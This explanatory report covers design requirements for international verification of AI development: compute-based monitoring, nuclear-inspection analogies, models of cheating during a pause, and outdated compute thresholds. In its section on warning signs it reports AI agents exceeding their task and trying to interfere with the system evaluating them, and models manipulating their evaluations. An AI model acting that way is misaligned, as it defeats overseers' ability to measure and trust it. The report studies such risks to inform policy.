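# Design requirements for international verification of AI development

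## What verification between states is for, and where the four requirements come from

International verification of AI development means collecting and assessing evidence on whether states follow the rules they have agreed on for building advanced AI. Most of the proposed rules concern training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities by processing enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. States might cap the size of a training run or require safety tests before a developer starts a larger one. No such limit is in force between states today. Researchers are already working on ways to check compliance, partly because some methods need new hardware that would take years to build, and partly because states may refuse to sign a limit they cannot check.

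A verification regime can catch violations too late, fall out of date, leak secrets or come under one government's control. Four requirements, which often appear together, address these failures. The regime should act before harm is done (anticipation), change as AI changes (adaptability), protect the secrets of states and companies (privacy), and have several member states that share control (multilateral participation).

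### The assurance dilemma

Two states can both want an agreement and still fail to reach one, because each fears holding back while the other carries on in secret. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call this the assurance dilemma. As an example, they cite US Vice President JD Vance's answer when an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider pausing AI development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

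Some invented numbers show how much this fear matters. Suppose a state scores mutual restraint at 3, racing against a restrained rival at 2, a race by both at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks the rival will comply with probability p, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 1 + p, so it should hold back whenever p is above one half. Now suppose that holding back alone would give the rival a decisive military lead, and the state scores that outcome at −7. It then has to be almost 90 per cent sure that the rival will comply before it signs, even though mutual restraint is still its preferred outcome. Verification can raise p, because a rival that expects to get caught is less likely to cheat, and it can reduce the harm of being cheated by giving the state warning in time to react.

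This assumes that each state prefers mutual restraint to winning. If a state would rather race against a restrained rival (a 4 in place of the 2), confidence in the other side will not make it hold back, and it will comply only if cheating brings a penalty. It is an open question which case describes Washington and Beijing. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse predict that the assurance dilemma will become the main obstacle if the risks of AI become more salient to both governments.

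### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People often use the word "verification" for three different activities, which the history of arms control helps to distinguish. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reviews five international agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

Monitoring means gathering observations. Under the START treaties, which cut the long-range nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia, each side watched the other by satellite and agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Verification adds a judgement about whether the evidence fits the rule. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear sites, and the agency's board decides whether a state is keeping its commitments. Enforcement means compelling a state to comply or punishing it if it doesn't. The IAEA has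 no power to do either, but it can report a state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or take military action.

The distinction matters because one activity can succeed while another fails. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. The IAEA then inspected and found violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied, so the agreement broke down even though verification had worked. Under New START, the last of the START treaties, it was verification that broke down. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. Russia and the United States both said they would stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but Wasil and colleagues note that confirming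 this had become much harder.

### Why proposals centre on computing power

Inspectors need something they can count, and the best candidate is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, because it sits in physical chips. Data and algorithms are less suitable because anyone can copy them. So is the model itself, because nobody can yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove anything about them to another party.

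In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a panel of independent scientists gives five reasons for building verification on compute:

- It is necessary. Developers of the most capable models need huge amounts of it, and the amount they use in training roughly doubled every six months over a decade.
- It is detectable, because large-scale development happens in big clusters and data centres.
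- It is excludable: one party can deny it to another, as nobody can with a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, in operations per second, memory or the number of linked devices.
- It is concentrated. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse make much the same case, and call compute the ingredient of AI most like uranium.

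The third and fifth reasons are shakier than the others. States can withhold chips from each other and already do, and the UN board concedes that export controls make compute contested. A government that cannot buy the best chips has reason to distrust a scheme for counting them, and to make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy while China tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought the Chinese effort was probably many years behind. If it catches up, counting chips at a single manufacturer will no longer be enough.

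### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

Inspectors who check compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. Weapons need much higher enrichment than power stations do, so inspectors can tell from the material itself what it could be used for. Chips can't be checked this way because, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse put it, computations leave no physical traces. The processors in a data centre look the same whether they were used last month to forecast the weather or to train a forbidden model.

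Working chips draw power, and the chips in a large training run constantly exchange data. The UN board describes tamper-detecting meters that could record both, but adds that these meters cannot show anything about what happens inside the computation. An inspector could therefore get decent evidence of how much computing took place, but very little of what it was for. That might be enough to verify a rule that only caps the amount of computing, but it would not be enough for a rule that permits one kind of training and forbids another.

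The other difference is timing. The IAEA can work out how often to inspect from a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI with any confidence, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and researchers do not understand well how training compute affects performance. It is therefore unclear whether yearly inspections would be ample or far too infrequent.

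Both problems are reasons to rely less on visiting inspectors and more on the chips themselves. An AI chip is a general-purpose computer, so engineers can add a hardware-enabled mechanism, a security function in or around the chip that reports on its use or restricts it. Every iPhone already has something similar, a subsystem called the Secure Enclave that guards cryptographic keys and helps to stop unauthorised software. The more modest ideas for AI chips include a location check to catch smuggling and a licence without which the chip will not run. Experts disagree sharply about whether any such mechanism could work reliably between rival governments. The UN board gathered estimates ranging from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility.

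### Four requirements, and an older list to test them against

In June 2025 Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse set out four features that an effective regime built on such hardware should have. It should be pre-emptive, because AI could do harm so great that a penalty afterwards would be pointless. It should be flexible, because people will learn more about the risks as AI develops and will want to change the rules. It should be privacy-preserving, because states and companies may reject chips that send details of their work to a regulator or an adversary. And it should be multilateral, because the parties will trust the mechanism only if each can examine the design and none can rewrite the rules alone.

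Ammann also co-wrote the proposal for flexHEG, a secure processor attached to AI chips that would check compliance with rules locally, and the article matches each of the four features to something flexHEG would do. The design may therefore have come before the requirements. Wasil and colleagues provide a useful check because they started from treaties, a year earlier, and were not promoting a chip. Besides the IAEA and START, they studied the Biological Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods.

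| Requirement | Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse | Wasil and colleagues, with a case behind the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Verification itself | The premise of the whole article | Essential: the Biological Weapons Convention had none, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it |
| Anticipation | "Pre-emptive" | No matching lesson |
| Adaptability | "Flexible" | Agreements must adapt to new technology: New START had to deal with hypersonic weapons |
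| Privacy | "Privacy-preserving" | Agreements balance transparency against secrecy: the United States rejected a method for verifying the biological weapons ban over proprietary information |
| Multilateral participation | "Multilateral" | Agreements spread power by region and capability: the IAEA board has 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected ones |
| Sharing of benefits | A possible addition: access to advanced models for states that do not build their own | An incentive to join: the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy |

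Three of the four requirements have support in both lists, though not always with the same meaning. Wasil and colleagues treat secrecy as something negotiators trade away in proportion to the danger they see. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse hope that engineering can remove most of the need for this trade-off, by checking compliance on the chip and sending out little or nothing else. Shared control concerns seats and votes in the older list, and who may approve updates to a chip's code in the newer one. The historical support for shared control is also weaker than the table suggests, since a verification regime can evidently run for years without being multilateral. START had two members, which made decisions by consensus, and they settled their disputes through diplomacy until Russia stopped the inspections.

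Anticipation is the only one of the four requirements with no counterpart in the older list, because the earlier regimes mostly dealt with violations long after they began. Thirteen years passed between the exposure of Iran's programme and the deal that limited it, a delay the world could tolerate. The argument that it could not tolerate a similar delay with AI rests on a forecast of how fast and how badly things might go wrong, and the treaty record can neither confirm nor refute that forecast.

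### What states have agreed so far

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, came closest to an agreement on AI in September 2026, when Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to statements from both sides reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

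Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), a Chinese commentary that drew on a source close to the negotiations, expected the talks to cover a common grading of risks, a voice for more countries, and rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines and consequences for a side that failed to report. On the American side, Bessent expected the two countries to share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue.

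The results made public so far come from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November and contain little detail. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but mentions no agreement on either. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026)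 ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") still described the dialogue as set for that month.

Some of the pressure for more verification comes from outside government. In July 2026, leading figures at AI developers asked for tools to control the pace of development, and American and Chinese researchers have worked together on verification.

No agreement between states on AI development has verification provisions yet. The September and November understandings include no inspections and no body to judge whether either side is complying. The incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents. Reliance on self-reporting was one of the weaknesses that let the Soviet weapons programme go undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention.

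## Acting before harm is done

Anticipation means that a regime blocks a violation, or detects it early enough for other states to respond, before harm is done. For example, a state might accept a limit on training runs and then secretly try to exceed it. The regime blocks the violation if the state's chips cannot carry out such a run, and detects it in time if inspectors find the run while other states can still act.

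Deterrence keeps a state from starting a training run because the state expects a penalty larger than the gain. Incident handling, which people often confuse with deterrence, begins after a model has done damage, when governments warn each other and try to contain the damage. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is for incident handling, and would not stop or reveal a secret training run.

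Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee a response either. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council over breaches of its non-proliferation commitments, a step it had last taken two decades earlier (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Two months later Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the country was under threat of military attack (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*). Threats may be part of the response to a violation, but here they also gave Iran a reason to delay the monitoring that would reveal another.

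### Why punishing violations might not be enough

The case that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse make for a pre-emptive regime runs roughly as follows:

1. Breaking the rules could lead to a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, for example if people misuse a model or lose control of it and the result is a biological or nuclear disaster.
2. A penalty after such a catastrophe comes too late to be of any use.
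3. So the regime has to stop violations, because punishing them is not enough.

A penalty can deter a government that is considering cheating, even if imposing it would not repair the harm. The prospect of nuclear retaliation deters attacks, for example, although retaliation would not restore a destroyed city.

The argument therefore also depends on the premise that some governments would break the rules despite the penalty. This is plausible. A government that believes its training run is safe would expect no penalty if the run could be discovered only through a catastrophe. A government that hopes to gain a decisive lead may think that nobody will be able to punish it afterwards.

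Verification can prevent harm without blocking violations, because the harm comes some time after a violation starts. If inspectors can find the training run during that interval, and other states can make the violator stop, then timely detection is as good as blocking. Whether they can do so in time depends mainly on how long the interval lasts.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives reasons to think that the time for acting before harm is done ends when training ends. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but can then run it on a few. The weights of the top open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Developers save many copies during normal training, and nobody knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. An inspector who finds a dangerous model the day after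 training finishes is already late, because from then on someone has to watch every small cluster that could run it.

Blocking avoids this problem only if detection works too. Chips designed to block forbidden computations are of little use if someone tampers with them or keeps a stock of ordinary chips elsewhere. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) favours chips of this kind, but relies on inspectors and intelligence agencies to find both sorts of cheating, and assumes that the threat of retaliation will then deter it. So even if a regime is built on blocking, its designers need to know how quickly inspectors must find a violation.

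### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA cannot block a state that wants to build a bomb. It relies on timely detection, and has estimated how much material a bomb requires and how quickly a state could convert it. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for one explosive device. Its closest equivalent to breakout time is "conversion time", the time a state needs to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. These worst-case estimates assume that the state already has all the facilities, has tested the process and has made the non-nuclear parts.

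The agency derives timeliness goals from conversion times. These goals set how soon inspectors should detect missing material, and therefore how often they need to visit. The goals below come from the IAEA's 2001 edition. They apply where the agency has not been able to rule out undeclared material, and can be longer elsewhere.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
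|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, while the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect missing plutonium within a month. The ten days exclude transport and final assembly, which gives inspectors some more time, but a fast, well-prepared state might still finish a weapon before they detect the loss. The agency now also tailors its inspections to each state by mapping the routes the state could take to a weapon and estimating how much time there is to detect each step.

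Nobody could fill in a table like this for AI. The significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are the same in both editions of the glossary, published 21 years apart, because the physics of a bomb does not change. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls every year, by a factor of 3 to 60 in the estimates that Barnett collects. After two years, a "significant quantity" of compute would be between a ninth and a 3,600th of its original size. Nobody can give a conversion time either, because progress in AI is so hard to predict. It is also unclear what finished product inspectors would be trying to prevent, as they now try to prevent a bomb.

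Building a data centre is one stage of the process that has a measurable length, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses it to decide how much notice a state should give before leaving an agreement. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months, and the quickest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that members have time to stay ahead of an outsider that has just obtained enough chips and begun to build. This gives a rough breakout time for a newcomer, but the two states whose agreement would matter most already have large data centres and can skip the building stage.

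### A model of the shrinking response window

Even without a measured breakout time, the way it would change during a pause in AI development can be modeled. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does this for two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research, while their compute doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns to compute, each country's research capacity doubles only once a year.

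If the follower cheats, it advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods, which closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. Borrowed methods provide 81 per cent of its progress at the start, but it has less to borrow as it gets closer. It therefore needs 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that stands still. Those 12 months are the response window, the time the leader has to detect the cheating and resume development before it loses its lead.

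The gap in ability stays the same throughout the pause, but the window gets shorter. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has much more compute than it had when the pause began, so it closes the same gap in 5.74 months.

Whether the agreement survives this depends on what monitoring can achieve within the window and what it costs. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for a pause that both sides keep, 3.2 for cheating that goes unanswered, 1 for an open race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. If monitoring catches the cheat in time, the other country resumes development and the 3.2 turns into a 1. Let *m* be the average number of findings that monitoring would produce per month, and *w* the window in months. The chance of catching the cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−*mw*), and cheating does not pay as long as

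e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1 ≤ 2.5

This works out to *mw* ≥ 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. But monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. This limits *m* to about 0.0556. For both conditions to hold, the window must be at least 6.89 months long.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
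|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement stops holding after month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months.

In the model's baseline case, cooperation lasts until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, which is as far as the model goes for a planned pause of 36 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. All of these periods are well short of the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal for a US–Chinese agreement. If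 the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation lasts until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9, so each month of delay shortens cooperation by about four months.

Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but in the equations that growth is the only reason the window shrinks. A pause that also froze the number of chips in each country would therefore stop the window from shrinking. This would require a much larger sacrifice by both countries, which the model does not include.

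These dates are illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. The numbers are less believable than the mechanism, which is that a secret programme gets faster if compute grows and nothing else changes.

In the model, preventing cheating also takes far more monitoring than deterring it. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable would catch only 32 per cent of attempts in time, and the other 68 per cent would succeed. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what the two countries are willing to pay for. An agreement can therefore be stable in Gan's sense and still be far too risky for anyone who accepts the premise about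 irreversible catastrophe.

Another problem with relying on a response is that the threat to resume development gets weaker as AI gets more dangerous. In Gan's main example, the risk of catastrophe in a race is 40 per cent. In the underlying scenario it is 80 per cent, and at that level the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the threat does not deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, but the threat does not become credible until month 6.1, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

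A six-month lag is close to Finke's estimate of the American lead over China, which is around seven months. But the gap can change with each new model, so other values are worth testing. In the simplest version of Gan's formula, a follower that keeps pace and gets about four-fifths of its progress from borrowed methods needs twice its lag to catch up. A lag of seven months therefore gives a window of 14 months. A lag of three months gives a window of six months, which is below the critical 6.89, so the agreement could not begin.

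Whether an agreement is possible also depends on whether the follower needs the leader's methods. If the follower borrows nothing, an agreement is possible only if it is at least 7.3 months behind with half the leader's compute, or at least 11.6 months behind with equal compute. A seven-month lead is too short in both cases. The prospects for a verified pause therefore depend heavily on how much of China's progress comes from American methods. Gan infers this share from the scenario, and nobody in this debate has measured it directly.

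### Approving training runs and agreeing on warning signs

A regime can gain time to act by defining violations so that they occur earlier. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines a rule requiring an independent safety auditor to approve any training run with certain high-risk features, such as a very large amount of compute, before it starts. This rule suits inspectors who can measure the amount of computing but not its purpose, because a large unapproved run is a violation from its first day, whatever its purpose.

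The auditor has to decide whether to approve a training run before the model exists, and Barnett points out that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it. An auditor could examine the size of the run, the developer's plan and its safeguards, but would have to guess at the result. Approving the run in stages would help. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse suggest that training should continue only once the model has passed required tests, and one of Baker's sample rules would halt training if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level on an objective benchmark. None of these checks would cover a run on chips the auditor doesn't know about, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) predicts that hidden capacity will become harder to find as compute thresholds fall.

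Governments could also agree in advance on warning signs that oblige them to act. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries should negotiate when to brake and leave the overall speed of AI development alone. Wagman's suggested signs include:

- rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself
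- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development practices that leave humans less able to see what a system is doing.

When the signs show a dangerous ability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work before anyone reached that ability. Governments would agree on this response beforehand, so they would not have to negotiate it during a crisis. If Gan is even roughly right about how much harm delay causes, that could be very valuable.

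The hard part is deciding what counts as a warning sign. Wagman mentions an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. On a loose definition, this could already count as one of the signs, though nobody had yet agreed on a list. A usable agreement would therefore need a threshold for how much manipulation counts.

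Finke discusses a similar problem with the conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. Conditions that are easy to check tend to be poor measures of the risk, and companies with money at stake will work to satisfy the wording regardless of its intent. Warning signs have the same problem. Compute use is fairly easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. The share of research that AI does by itself is probably a better guide, but the evidence is in companies' internal records, which a foreign government cannot see.

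Another worry is that a false alarm could halt valuable work. When the IAEA tests a site's accounts for missing material, it usually sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. It can do this because it knows how accurate its measurements are. Nobody can calculate such a rate for signs of a catastrophe that has never happened. Gan's model avoids the issue by assuming that every finding is true.

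Wagman accepts that verification will be imperfect and wants cheating to be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying makes sense. So warning signs could prevent harm by a careless but honest government, but the scheme relies on deterrence against one that hides them.

### Building the system before anyone needs it

In a broader sense, anticipation can also mean having the verification system ready before the danger arrives. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), most of the proposed mechanisms are not yet mature, and some of the remaining work has to happen in sequence, so extra money would not speed it up much. If governments begin only after an AI disaster, they may therefore not have enough time.

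Baker adds a political reason, drawn from the history of nuclear inspections. Each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors started with research reactors and only later covered all the nuclear facilities in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before accepting them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Baker therefore recommends preparing for AI verification by developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and by setting up an initial, incomplete verification system. The early system would create legal powers and precedents, so that governments could close its gaps quickly once they had the will to.

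The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which pushed governments to strengthen the system. The agency launched its reform programme in 1993, and in 1997 its members adopted a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access. In 1999 the agency concluded for the first time that a state with such an agreement had no undeclared nuclear material. Repairing the system took years, far longer than the 18.9 months that the agreement in Gan's main example lasts.

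Baker notes that all the weapons programmes the weak system missed were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. Governments therefore had time to learn from the nuclear regime's failures. If the premise about irreversible catastrophe is correct, they might not have that time with AI, so an incomplete system is a reasonable place to start only if governments expect to improve it before they depend on it. Baker also thinks states would recognise a weak system as weak, because experts examine such systems closely. That would limit the danger of false confidence, but it also means an early system would do little to deter anyone.

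Barnett worries that governments could completely lose the ability to restrain AI while they wait. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways this might happen, from chip smuggling to war between the United States and China, and rates how easily governments could undo each. Barnett considers four reversible, including the lobbying power of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them. Barnett rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new methods that need far less compute, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model.

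Most of the reversible problems are political, while most of the irreversible ones are technical. Relations between Washington and Beijing may well improve, but some of the technical conditions for verification could be permanently lost by then. This weakens the common argument for delaying verification until relations improve.

A weakness of the argument is that it includes no date. Barnett says there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. Taken alone, this would justify acting urgently in any year, and a government couldn't use it to decide how much to spend. Barnett responds by choosing measures that cost relatively little now and keep the option of restraint open. They include locating existing chips, requiring new chips to report their location, making developers report their models' abilities and any incidents, and exchanging information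 with other governments about large data centres.

These measures would be useful under almost any later agreement, including one much milder than a pause. Barnett also wants governments to keep chip production concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. That is harder to count as a low-risk precaution, because export controls also push China to build its own supply, and other states would then have to persuade China to open that supply to inspection.

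## Keeping the rules current as AI changes

A regime that governments set up early will spend most of its life checking AI systems that nobody had built when they signed. Adaptability means that the parties can change the rules, thresholds and methods of checking as AI changes and as people learn more about its risks. The word covers changes of very different difficulty:

- The number in a rule. The parties might lower a cap on training from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵.
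- What the rule measures. They might stop counting operations and limit a model's score on some test.
- How inspectors check. They might replace visits to data centres with records that the chips produce.

Inspectors can work much as before when only a number in a rule changes. If the rule starts measuring something different, they may need access to things they have never seen, such as the model itself. New methods of checking may require new legal rights or new hardware, although firmware updates could make some changes to chips already in use.

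### Why a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

Most proposals for an AI treaty contain a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which the rules apply to a training run. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers have chosen thresholds at or above the top of that range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a vetoed California bill both used 10²⁶.

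The compute threshold is a first filter, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so potentially more dangerous. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Suppose that reaching some capability takes C₀ operations today, and that this requirement halves every *d* months. After *t* months it takes

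C(*t*) = C₀ × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

The estimates that Barnett collected in 2026, a fall by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, correspond to a *d* of about 7.6 months at the slow end and 2.0 months at the fast end. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the formula gives:

| Months from now | Threefold fall a year (*d* ≈ 7.6) | Sixtyfold fall a year (*d* ≈ 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 12 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
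| 24 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 36 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

Even at the slow rate, a developer could reach the capability after one year with a third of the compute, well below a threshold of 10²⁶. At the fast rate, the compute required falls below 10²¹, the strictest threshold in the review, within three years. Progress may well not continue at sixtyfold a year for three years, but nobody can rule out a rate between those in the two columns.

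The same decline in required compute would undermine a treaty with several tiers. One draft in the review, by Tolga Bilge, would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that starts at the banned level drops below 10²³ FLOP in five years, and anyone may then build it outside the laboratory. If it falls sixtyfold a year, this takes 16 months.

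Developers of leading models already work below one of these thresholds. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models advanced the state of the art. The reporting rule in Biden's order would not have covered them even if it had still been in force.

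The disclosure alarmed some supporters of compute verification. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for most of the proposed agreements, and another user concluded that secret projects would be easier than the Plan A proposal had assumed. A third user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest may have used more. Nesov thinks the thing that matters is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods cut this by a factor of three, so a repeat would still need 10²⁶ FLOP. If the guess is right, 10²⁶ is a meaningful boundary today, but it would be three times too high after another improvement of the same size.

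### Compute that a training threshold does not count

Developers can also make a model more capable by using more compute when it runs. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which suggests that they contributed to it, although other things also changed in 2024.

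Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should cover the compute used to run a model after training. Leaving it out understates what the model can do. Including it gives inspectors a much bigger job, because a model may run for years after its training ends, and much of that use is ordinary commercial work that no treaty is meant to restrict.

A developer can also save training compute through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its much larger R1 model, and their scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply. A threshold that counts only the smaller model's training leaves out the compute used to train the stronger one. The parties could agree to add the stronger model's share, but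 inspectors would then need to know where the training data came from, and ordinary text doesn't reliably show which model wrote it.

The threshold therefore needs frequent revision. A number is out by a factor of *k* after *d* × log₂ *k* months, so to keep the error below a factor of two, the parties would have to revise it every 7.6 months at the slow rate and every two months at the fast one. One treaty draft in the review has members meet in Geneva at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revision as often as every couple of months. Domestic laws delegate the task. The EU's AI Office can revise the European threshold, and the American measures gave the same job to the Secretary of Commerce and a California state agency. States have no common agency of this kind for AI, so they would have to revise an international threshold through treaty procedures.

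### How long treaties take to change

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has two procedures for change, and its members used both in London on 29 June 1990. They agreed an adjustment, which turned a planned halving of the main CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and an amendment, which brought further chemicals under control, including carbon tetrachloride.

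An adjustment can tighten the timetable for chemicals already on the treaty's list but cannot add new ones. It binds every member six months after the official notice, without new ratification. This one took effect in March 1991. The amendment needed ratification by 20 members, so it did not take effect until August 1992, and it bound only the members that ratified it. The same governments had agreed to both on the same day, so the 17-month difference came from the procedure.

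Amendments can leave members under different rules for years. Another amendment to the protocol, agreed in Kigali in 2016, limited a family of refrigerants that warm the climate. China accepted it in 2021 and the United States ratified it in 2022. If an AI treaty worked like this, whichever of the two ratified first would be bound by the tighter limit while the other was not, which is what governments fear in the assurance dilemma.

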